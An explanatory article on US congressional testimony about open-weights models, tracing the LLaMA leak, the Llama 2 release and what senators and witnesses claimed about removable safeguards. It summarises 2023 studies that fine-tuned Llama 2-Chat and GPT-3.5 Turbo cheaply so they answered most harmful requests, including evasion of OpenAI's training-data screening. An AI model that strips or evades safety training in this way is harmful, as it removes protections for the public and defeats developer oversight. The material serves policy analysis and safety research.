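# Open-weights models and removable safeguards in US congressional testimony

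## The LLaMA leak and the argument it started

An open-weights model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. Such models became controversial in the United States Congress in 2023. Several senators and witnesses argued that a company loses control of a model after releasing it, and that people who download the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Defenders of open release replied that the danger was small or unproven, and that openness made the technology safer. The dispute centered on LLaMA, a language model that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, offered to selected researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, copies were freely available online.

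### Weights, training and refusals

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and its predictions depend on its weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to an input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples. The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and train it further.

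The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained to refuse anything. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller data set to make it better at a particular task or to change how it responds. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give an example in *LLAMA 2*, their paper on LLaMA's successor. They asked two versions of the same chat model to write a scam email requesting $10,000. The early version, which had not yet gone through the main stage of safety training, wrote the email. In it, a traveller robbed of wallet and phone asked for money to get home, with blanks for the names and the place. The later version declined, called the request unethical and potentially illegal, and offered to help with something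 else.

Several months of work separated the two versions. Annotators first wrote requests designed to draw out harmful answers, along with safe answers to them, and the team trained the model to imitate the safe answers. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the annotators switched to comparing the model's answers and picking the safer one. The team used their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers for safety, and then adjusted the chat model towards answers that scored well. Finally, the team had the model answer requests with an instruction to be safe and responsible placed in front of them, and trained it to give the same kind of answer without the instruction.

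All of this changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same file of numbers as everything else the model has learned. Anyone who downloads that file can retrain the model in another direction. Pretraining the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of processor time, whereas Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting written examples for the first stage of fine-tuning at 27,540. The later stages drew on more than a million human comparisons, so building the safety training took substantial work, but that doesn't show how much work it takes to undo.

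Safety training is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure against misuse. Other safeguards work outside the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and bans on abusive accounts. A company can apply these when it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers reach the model only through a website or programming interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Researchers commonly judge a safeguard inside the model by its refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests the model declines, and its tamper resistance, how well the refusals survive deliberate changes to the weights.

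### Why "open source" is an imprecise name

Most senators and witnesses called downloadable models "open source", and so did Meta. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, uses the term more strictly. Among other things, it requires that a licence not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The group argued in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Llama 2 fails both tests. Companies with 700 million or more monthly users have to request a licence from Meta, a condition that Fortune (2023) noted would affect some of its social media rivals, and Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits certain uses. The group repeated its complaint about the next generation of models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

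The licence is only part of the problem with calling these models "open source". Programmers can read and edit source code, while weights are billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly obscure even to the people who trained them. A developer can also publish the weights and keep back the training data, the training code or the documentation, which is why NTIA treats openness as a spectrum. With Llama 2, Meta supplied weights and starting code, but described its training data only in general terms. "Open-weights" is more exact because it refers to the one property at issue in Congress, that anyone can get the weights. LLaMA was not an open-weights model when Meta announced it, but the leak made it one in practice.

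### From the leak to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would grant access case by case to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. A noncommercial licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta said it was sharing the model because outside researchers could not otherwise study how large models work or reduce their known faults, such as bias and false statements. Approved researchers received the weights themselves, so each had a copy that could be redistributed.

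A torrent of LLaMA appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets users download a file in pieces from one another, without a central server that a company could ask to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that more torrents followed, and that somebody proposed adding a link to one of them to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

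Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models with researchers. It also appears to have sent copyright takedown requests. At least one GitHub page carrying the model went offline, but the torrents kept spreading.

The leaked LLaMA was a base model. The Verge described it as a "raw" system that took a fair amount of skill to set up and had not yet been fine-tuned for conversation. Stella Biderman, who directs the research laboratory EleutherAI, said that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. The second-smallest needed only one professional graphics processor, of a kind that cloud companies rented out for a few dollars an hour. The leaked model also had no trained refusals to remove. It raised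 the question of control, and removing safety training became a prominent issue with later models that had such training.

The leak immediately divided opinion. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous capability. On the other side, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but there seemed to be no documented cases. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, described the disagreement in terms that both sides kept using afterwards: outside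 scrutiny helps people find a model's faults, but public access makes it easier for bad actors to manipulate.

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after two senators wrote to Meta about the leak, the company released Llama 2 publicly, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model and argued that open release was safer because many developers could test the models and fix problems together. In *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, Confino (2023) contrasted this with the view of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that open-sourcing AI would come to look "just not wise".

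The release included the base model and the safety-trained chat model, each in three sizes. Meta held back a fourth size because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. A user who wanted no refusals could now start from the base model or take the chat model and try to train the refusals away. Touvron and colleagues said that developers should add further safety measures to the base model before deploying it. One week later, on 25 July, the senators' subcommittee held the hearing at which the safeguards of such models came up.

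### What counts as evidence in Congress

Statements about LLaMA and its successors reached Congress in several forms, which differ in what they can prove.

A witness at a Senate hearing normally submits a prepared statement in advance. It is the fullest version of the witness's case, with room for qualifications and references, and the best guide to what the witness was ready to defend. The oral testimony is usually a shortened version, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. It may leave out qualifications that appear in the written statement. Its advantage is that senators can press the witness on it, though an answer given on the spot may be looser than the same person's written account. The senators' questions are weaker evidence of what they personally think, because committee staff often draft them.

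After the hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. Replying in writing gives witnesses time to check figures and name sources, but nobody can interrupt them, and a vague reply may stand. The committee may print these replies in the hearing record alongside the transcript, the prepared statements, and letters from people who never testified, as Palmer (2007) explained in an earlier edition of the guide. The printed volume can therefore contain material that no senator had seen on the day of the hearing. Committees usually publish their transcripts but have no duty to do so. Most hearings appear in print six months to a year later, and some never appear, according to *Committee Hearings*, a guide from ProQuest, which publishes congressional documents.

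The letter that the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) sent to Meta on 6 June shows what the two senators who signed it believed and wanted to know. It is not testimony, and its factual claims about LLaMA need support from other sources.

Closed meetings leave the smallest public record. Most hearings are open, although a committee can vote to close one for reasons set out in Senate rules (Congressional Research Service, 2010). The AI Insight Forums that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened in the autumn of 2023 were not committee hearings, and the discussion took place in private. A participant's published statement shows what that person submitted, but outsiders depend on attendees' recollections for what people said.

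Even sworn, carefully sourced testimony establishes only what a witness told Congress. Only experiments can show whether someone can remove a model's refusals for a given sum.

### The four premises

The argument for restricting the release of weights has four premises, and people who reject it do not all reject the same one.

1. **Released weights cannot be recalled or supervised.** There are two claims here. To recall a model would mean getting every copy back or making it useless. To supervise it would mean seeing what users do and stopping some of them. NTIA held that developers who publish weights give up both powers, since they can neither rescind access nor moderate use. Takedown requests and licence terms are the obvious candidates for whatever control remains.

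2. **Safety training can be removed from them cheaply.** "Cheaply" may refer to money, computing time or skill, and a method could be cheap in one respect and demanding in another. It also matters how far the refusal rate falls and whether the altered model stays as capable as before. Removal in this sense differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so as to slip past the refusals and leaves the weights as they were. For a base model such as the leaked LLaMA this premise drops out, because there is nothing to remove.

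3. **The altered model adds serious danger.** The relevant quantity is marginal risk: the danger that a released model adds beyond what the internet, closed models and other tools already allow. A model that will write a scam email adds little if scammers have cheaper ways to get one. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open counterpart to LLaMA, told VentureBeat exactly this about spam after the senators' letter appeared. Christopher Manning, then director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA but thought the risk acceptable, partly because it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models. His reason has a limit built into it, since open models might grow more capable.

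4. **Rules on release would reduce that danger.** A rule could fail even if the first three premises hold. Developers beyond its reach might publish equivalent models, and William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, asked in the same VentureBeat article what the US government could do about a strong model that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had already made public. A rule might also cost more in lost research and competition than it saves in harm. Manning's preference was often to regulate what people do with the technology and to leave its availability alone.

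## What witnesses and senators claimed about safeguards

The case for restricting the release of weights depends partly on the claim that people can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Most senators and witnesses who discussed safeguards in 2023 were making a different claim, though much of what they said sounds similar. Together they made three claims about safeguards, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

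One claim is that a developer released a model with no safeguards. A tester can check this by sending harmful requests to the unmodified model and counting how many it answers.

Another claim is that people can remove the safeguards from a model that refused harmful requests when it was released. Testing this claim requires measuring the refusal rate before and after someone alters the weights, and recording how much the alteration cost.

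The last claim is that people can cheaply retrain a model for a harmful task, such as writing abusive posts. The evidence for this claim is how well the retrained model does the task and how much the retraining cost. The claim can hold even if the original model never refused anything, because retraining can also start from a base model.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. A model released without safeguards has none to remove. A model that no longer refuses requests may still be bad at the task a criminal has in mind, since removing refusals doesn't give it new skills. Someone could, in principle, train a chatbot to write abusive posts while it still refuses requests about weapons.

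### The letter of 6 June 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak and claimed that safeguards were missing. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

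Their main example was a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of a difficult situation. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse on ethical grounds, whereas LLaMA would write the note and would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They concluded that Meta "appears to have done little to restrict the model" from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks.

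The senators footnoted many of their other examples but gave no source for this comparison. They did not say who had tried the request, which of the four sizes of LLaMA had answered it, or how many attempts it took. One request also can't establish a refusal rate. The result is still unsurprising, because LLaMA was a base model and ChatGPT had received safety training.

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, described the effect of such training in his prepared statement for the subcommittee's July hearing. Without training on people's rankings of its answers, he wrote, ChatGPT would be prone to making racist remarks, advising people how to commit suicide and helping to develop bioweapons (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). The training made such answers less frequent but did not eliminate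 them. His list overlaps with what the senators reported about LLaMA.

The senators had a reasonable basis for their complaint, but they were comparing a finished consumer product with a model at an earlier stage of development. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so their example could not show how well the model would have kept its refusals if it had been.

In the letter, the senators also combined two kinds of protection when they accused Meta of acting "without much discernable forethought, preparation, or safeguards". They criticised the "seemingly minimal protections built into LLaMA's release", meaning the barriers between the weights and the general public, and separately criticised the lack of restrictions on the model's answers. Stricter vetting of researchers might have prevented the leak, whereas refusal training would have changed only the model's answers.

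As examples of misuse, the senators said that people had used Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, to make violent and sexual pictures, including pornographic fakes of real people. They added that 96% of such fakes feature women, but the headline of the Fast Company article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. They also said that people had used LLaMA itself to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

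The letter also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after release. The senators attributed the takedown to incorrect information and troubling responses. The headline of the Gizmodo article they cited also mentions rising costs. Of their examples, Alpaca comes closest to the claim about cheap retraining, because the Stanford team modified Meta's weights. But the senators cited it for its faults and did not discuss how much work it took to build.

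Blumenthal and Hawley criticized Meta in the letter, but they also saw benefits in open release. They called open source software and data an "extraordinary resource" for science, technical standards and transparency. They found compelling the argument that open access helps people develop safeguards, because a larger community can find and fix a model's weaknesses. Researchers with the full model could run kinds of tests that were harder on closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The senators also warned that concentrating expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the incumbents.

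The senators also conceded that people had misused ChatGPT, citing examples including malware, phishing campaigns, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. This complicates the contrast with LLaMA, because ChatGPT's refusals had evidently not stopped everyone. They answered that a company running a central service could update and control it more effectively, at least at that stage of the technology.

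The senators asked Meta nine questions and requested replies by 15 June. They first asked what risk assessments Meta had carried out for the original release, how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked how Meta had responded to the leak, including whether it had tried to track misuse or sent takedown notices. Other questions were about whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through a programming interface or a restricted environment on its own systems, whether it had rules for withholding a model because of its size or capabilities, and whether it could publish a risk assessment like OpenAI's for GPT-4. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data.

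In the third question, the one closest to safety training, the senators asked what Meta had done during and after LLaMA's training to prevent people from abusing the released model, for example in fraud or cybercrime. None of the nine questions concerned whether users could remove a model's safeguards. That is understandable in a letter about a base model, but the letter is therefore not evidence that senators had raised the problem of removal by June.

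### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Seven weeks later the subcommittee held a hearing in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the transcript as *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). Blumenthal presided, and Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn attended. The hearing lasted a little over two hours.

Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Russell testified under oath. Amodei was the chief executive of Anthropic, which sold access to its Claude models and kept the weights private. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal who helped develop deep learning, the method underlying modern language models. All three witnesses had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

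None of the three witnesses represented a developer of open-weights models, so nobody on the panel had the job of defending Meta's release of Llama 2 a week earlier. Bengio did tell the senators that he had supported open source throughout his scientific career. Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. Blumenthal called the commitments a start, but unspecific and unenforceable. He said he wanted the hearing to help the senators write laws.

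Much of the discussion concerned other subjects, such as elections, biological weapons and the supply of computer chips. Bengio made his remark about cheap tuning after Blumenthal asked what the witnesses saw as the immediate threats to the 2024 vote. Amodei recommended watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it later. Bengio agreed but pointed out that some companies had released their model weights publicly, and that not everyone who used them would obey a watermarking law.

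Bengio said somebody could also take a company's public pretrained model and tune it to a particular task "without huge computing resources". Training such a model might cost a hundred million, he said, whereas tuning it would be "something very cheap". His example was training a model to behave like an internet troll, for which plenty of sample material already existed. He also mentioned more powerful deepfakes. Bengio said he did not know how to fix the problem, but when Blumenthal invited suggestions, he proposed that an immediate step would be to avoid releasing more large pretrained models.

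Bengio's claim is that retraining is cheap. He did not say that the model would have refused to write abusive posts before somebody tuned it, and his argument works equally well for a base model. He gave no price beyond "very cheap" and named no model or experiment. He explained that the developer has already paid for the expensive stage of training, so the user pays only for the adjustment. That reasoning is sound, but it is less clear how far it applies to other harmful tasks. Examples of trolling are easy to collect, whereas somebody who wanted a model to give reliable instructions for making a pathogen would need good examples of such instructions, or a model that already had the knowledge.

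Bengio's remark gives a reason to suspect that safety training is fragile. A model learns to refuse through fine-tuning, so if a small amount of further training can change its behaviour, it may also reduce its refusals. But this is an inference from what he said. Only experiments like those researchers later ran on safety-trained models can show how many refusals disappear and whether the model's other abilities suffer.

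Blumenthal returned to released models near the end of the hearing. He said he knew of a group that had created a version of Stable Diffusion expressly to make nonconsensual sexual material. This is also a claim about retraining, since he was describing people who adapted a model for a particular harmful use. He didn't name the group or the version, cite a source, mention the cost, or say whether the group had removed a safeguard.

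Blumenthal then said that Meta had released the first version of LLaMA with "not much consideration of risk", whereas the second had more documentation of its safety work. He still suspected that business interests were driving Meta's decisions. He objected to Meta's motives but did not argue that users could undo the safety work on Llama 2. He also described the first LLaMA as having been released to the public, overlooking the application process that Meta had set up for researchers.

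Bengio replied that releasing a potentially dangerous system opened the door to all bad actors. As systems became more capable, he said, those people would not need strong expertise or huge amounts of computing power to take advantage of them. "Take advantage" could cover running a model as well as retraining it, so this answer is broader than his earlier one about elections.

Two of the prepared statements also mentioned repurposing. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, listed ways irresponsible people might obtain a dangerous system even if companies like his took precautions. They could build one from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or "repurpose open-source models" if powerful enough ones became available. He was writing about models he expected to exist in the future and did not claim that anyone could turn LLaMA into a weapon.

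Russell provided the only detailed example. He cited researchers who found that they could easily redirect their drug-discovery AI system to propose toxic compounds. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. This is evidence that people can quickly turn a useful system to a harmful purpose, but the system was specialised for chemistry and the researchers were experimenting with their own model. Russell did not present it as a case of anyone removing a safeguard.

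The subcommittee had seen a simpler kind of adaptation on 16 May 2023, when Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said he found the prospect of a false political endorsement in his voice frightening. He did not name the voice software in his opening remarks, so the demonstration is not evidence about downloadable models in particular.

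### Did anyone say that fine-tuning removes safeguards?

Nobody at the July hearing said outright that fine-tuning removes a model's safety training, and none of the three prepared statements contains the claim. Amodei came closest when he explained that a company loses control over a model once it releases the weights, then said there might be ways to release models so that it was "harder to circumvent the guardrails". He called this a much harder problem and urged the senators to challenge advocates of open release to solve it.

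Amodei's remark implies that people can get around the guardrails of a released model, perhaps easily, but it doesn't specify how. They might retrain the weights, delete a filter from the surrounding software, or use a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged. He mentioned no experiment and no cost. Anyone who cites this passage as testimony that fine-tuning removes safeguards is adding the method themselves.

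Amodei's prepared statement described fine-tuning as a safeguard. Anthropic had studied whether AI systems could help people misuse biology and had found early signs of danger. It then fine-tuned its models to make them less likely to answer potentially harmful biological questions, and built separate systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. The statement gave senators good evidence that further training can change whether a model refuses. Amodei did not add that someone with the weights could use further training to make the model more likely to answer such questions.

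Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, argued that a person can fairly easily replace an AI system's beneficial goal with a malicious one by "modifying its instructions", which means typing something different. A system that summarises reports could be made to generate disinformation instead. This argument is easy to mistake for the removal claim, but it does not require altering the model's weights. Bengio pointed out that people without expertise had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing dangerous pathogens and finding weaknesses in computer security. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, so these people could not have altered them.

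Russell criticized safety training more harshly than either of the others. His prepared statement called OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods "highly porous" and compared them to a nuclear plant that leaks continuously and explodes frequently. He cited an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and advised the students on how to obtain them. The researchers concluded that the usual training with human feedback was inadequate to prevent this. Elsewhere in the statement, Russell warned that the spread of open-source models would make rules harder to enforce, but he did not connect this to safety training by arguing that people who download a model can remove it.

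A safeguard that fails against a cleverly worded request has different implications for open release than one that somebody removes by retraining the weights. If safety training often fails against such requests, closed models have the same weakness, and the difference between Claude and Llama 2 is smaller. Retraining is a particular concern once the weights have left the developer's control. Russell's testimony therefore supports doubts about safety training in general, but it is weaker evidence that openly released models are uniquely unsafe.

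Timing may explain part of the gap. Llama 2-Chat had been available for only a week when the witnesses spoke, so they would have had little opportunity to cite experiments on it. They were also focused on future systems. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on what AI might do in two or three years.

Conclusions about the July 2023 hearing may not apply to the subcommittee's other hearings. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified in May. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed the transcript of that hearing with their answers to senators' written questions and a letter from Stability AI, which had no witness on the panel. The July volume's table of contents lists no written answers, although Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks.

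A later hearing, on 17 September 2024, focused on people who had worked inside AI companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists four witnesses, including David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. He told the senators that he had worked on the company's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, where he helped lead efforts against election interference and drive research on ethical AI systems. That experience gave him a closer view of Meta than any of the July witnesses had, but it is not itself evidence of how easily someone can alter a model.

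Another witness, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, said that security weaknesses had persisted there for long periods. He said that he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. A thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, just as a member of the public can retrain a published one, so removable safeguards are also a concern for closed models if their developers fail to protect the weights.

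By then, "safeguards" had become a general promise as well as a technical term. Opening the September hearing, Blumenthal recalled that Altman had visited his office and assured him there would be "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails". Red-teaming finds faults in a model, but a developer can do a great deal of it without making the eventual safeguards any harder to remove.

### The claims applied to particular models

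Blumenthal mentioned LLaMA, Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion together in his remarks, but the three claims apply differently to each. Llama 2 also needs two entries, because Meta released both a base model and a safety-trained version.

| Model | Missing safeguards | Removable safeguards | Cheap retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | True of trained refusals | Does not apply, as there were no trained refusals | Bengio's argument applies, and Alpaca was an early adaptation |
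| Llama 2 base model | True of trained refusals | Does not apply, for the same reason | Bengio's argument applies |
| Llama 2-Chat | False | Applies, but needs an experiment | Bengio's argument applies, though existing refusals might interfere |
| Stable Diffusion | Blumenthal did not describe its safeguards | Unclear from his example | He described an adapted version but gave no cost |

The June letter was right that the first LLaMA did not refuse requests. Whether this was a failing depends on the model's intended use. Meta intended it for researchers, for whom a model that nobody has yet trained to hide problems such as bias is useful. It was less suitable for the public, who got access through a leak. The senators' strongest complaint was therefore that Meta should have expected the leak when it decided what to release to researchers.

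Llama 2-Chat addressed part of the complaint in the senators' June letter. Meta had trained the model to refuse a fraudulent request much like the one in the letter, and had published an account of how it did this training. The June criticism would have been wrong if applied to Llama 2-Chat, but it still fit the base model, which Meta released on the same day and which was just as easy to download.

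Even so, the cost of removing safeguards from the chat model mattered. The chat model could already hold a conversation and follow instructions, while someone starting with the base model would have to train it to do both. The cheaper it was to train away the chat model's refusals, the more effort a person could save by starting with it instead of the base model.

Stable Diffusion is the hardest of the three to classify, partly because Blumenthal used it to make different points. In the June letter, he and Hawley referred to harmful images that people had made with the generator, which suggests that safeguards were missing or ineffective. In July, he referred to a version people had created to make such images, which suggests retraining. He did not explain on either occasion what safeguards Stability AI had supplied, so his examples cannot show that anyone removed them.

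The idea of removing safeguards is also broader for image generators than for chatbots. A developer can protect an image generator with a separate filter that checks each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as unacceptable. Someone who runs the program on their own computer may be able to leave out the filter without changing the weights. Evidence that people bypassed such a filter would show that the safeguard was removable, but it would reveal little about Llama 2-Chat, whose refusals are part of the weights. How easily those refusals can be removed depends on how much retraining it takes.

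## Studies of how cheaply safety training can be removed

When Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified on 25 July 2023, researchers had shown that they could cheaply retrain a released model, but they had not yet reported how many refusals such retraining removes. Preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from four groups reported those measurements in October 2023, too late for the witnesses to cite.

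### Evidence available by the July hearing

In March 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, an early example of cheap retraining. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Shadow Alignment* that base models such as LLaMA do not follow instructions well at first. The Stanford team turned LLaMA into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on a set of instructions with suitable answers.

Alpaca supports Bengio's remark that tuning a released model is very cheap compared with training one. It does not show that safety training can be removed, because the original LLaMA, on which Alpaca was built, had not been trained to refuse requests.

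In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) later fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca, the Stanford team's set of examples of ordinary tasks. The share of test requests that the model gave a seriously harmful answer to rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Even a user with no bad intentions could weaken the safety training by accident, but this result also dates from October.

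Other people were publishing altered models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and advertising them as "uncensored". *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) lists versions of Llama 2 and two other model families that lacked guardrails. The list dates from October, and Llama 2 had been public for only a week at the time of the July hearing, so most of the Llama 2 versions probably appeared after the hearing.

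*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that the makers of these community models usually started from the Llama 2 base model and trained it on examples that contained no refusals. Most of the models were not examples of removing safety training either, because they had never been trained to refuse. For somebody who wants an unrestricted chatbot, though, the result is much the same.

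### The October 2023 experiments

All four groups used roughly the same method. They took a chat model that usually refused harmful requests, measured its refusal rate, fine-tuned it on a small set of examples, and measured again. Yang and colleagues altered eight models from five organisations. Qi and colleagues altered Llama 2-Chat and a closed OpenAI model. Gade and colleagues altered the middle size of Llama 2-Chat, which has 13 billion weights, and Lermen and colleagues also altered the largest, which has 70 billion.

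| Study | Model | Reported cost | Test | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | One hour on a graphics processor | 200 questions | Answered 0% | Answered 99.5% | Average on six tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | No price given | 330 requests | 0.3% of answers rated most harmful | 50.0% after 10 examples, 80.0% after 100 | Not part of the main results |
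| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Under $0.20 for 10 examples | The same 330 requests | 1.8% rated most harmful | 88.8% after 10 examples, 91.8% after 100 | Not part of the main results |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | Under $200 | 520 requests | Refused 99.03% | Refused 2.11% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Under $200 | 783 requests | Refused 78.9% | Refused 0.4% | 62% to 63% on an exam-style test, 82% to 83% on a commonsense test |

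The percentages are not directly comparable. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5 and counted only those that scored 5, the most harmful. Yang and colleagues counted any answer that broke the rules, which is an easier standard to meet. The gap between 80.0% and 99.5% may be due as much to the scoring as to the training.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect is general. Their test questions concerned illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had left out of the training examples. Across the eight models, the share of questions answered rose from between 0% and 25.5% to between 98.0% and 99.5% after the models were altered. Although the team had trained only on English, the altered 13-billion-weight Llama model also answered more than 90% of the questions in Chinese and French, up from less than 20% in each language.

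Software can miss a refusal or flag one that isn't there. Yang and colleagues noticed that a model would sometimes object to a question and then answer it, so after an automatic check they read the remaining responses themselves. Gade and colleagues hired three people to judge responses to a second set of 783 requests without knowing which model had written them. The judges disagreed in 3% of cases. By their judgments, the altered model complied with about 99.5% of requests in most categories and about 90% of requests for hate speech.

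Gade and colleagues also compared their model with the "uncensored" version of the same Llama 2 model that ranked highest on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The community model refused 13.26% of the 520 requests, while theirs refused 2.11%, and an evaluator rated the community model's answers as less useful in every category. In this one comparison, retraining the chat model worked better than downloading an existing uncensored version, but the community model was free and still complied with most harmful requests.

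Lermen and colleagues first reported that the largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 618 of the 783 requests (78.9%) before it was altered and 0.4% afterward. In a 2024 revision, they changed these figures to 744 (95%) and 0.6%. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than the altered model's refusal rate, which was below 1% in both versions.

The team also tried a simple jailbreak. In the first version, it cut the refusal rate of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models to between 30% and 50% on the set of 520 requests. Retraining was more effective, since the retrained models refused no requests with the jailbreak and very few without it.

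The four preprints are not fully independent. Lermen and Jeffrey Ladish worked on two of them, which share a set of test requests. They also had a position on policy. In an earlier post, *unRLHF*, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) described the work as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". Both teams withheld their training examples and exact methods to make them hard to copy, which also makes their precise figures harder to check.

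Yang and colleagues, however, wrote that they supported open release and wanted to make it safer. They obtained the same general result with different training examples and test questions, and with models from several countries. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one group's methods or politics.

### Altering a closed model through its developer's service

Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They did not have the model's weights, which OpenAI kept. Instead, they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which trained a private copy of the model on examples a customer uploaded and let the customer use that copy through OpenAI's servers.

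OpenAI screened customers' training examples, but the team's examples did not trigger its checks. The researchers then wrote ten more examples with no openly harmful content. Training on them raised the share of requests whose responses received the most harmful rating from 0% to 87.3%. Even training on the ordinary Alpaca examples raised this share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

A company that runs the training can respond to such attacks in ways that the publisher of a downloadable model cannot. Qi and colleagues tested one response by adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to 100 harmful ones. The rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. OpenAI could require this mixture for every customer, but someone retraining a downloaded model can leave the safe examples out. The team told OpenAI about its results before publication to help the company improve its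 defences.

Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarised the findings for policymakers in a January 2024 brief, which said that ten harmful examples caused both ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to respond to most harmful prompts. This slightly overstates the result for Llama if only the most harmful answers count, since exactly half of its answers received the top harmfulness rating in the original experiment. The price of less than 20 cents applies only to the OpenAI model.

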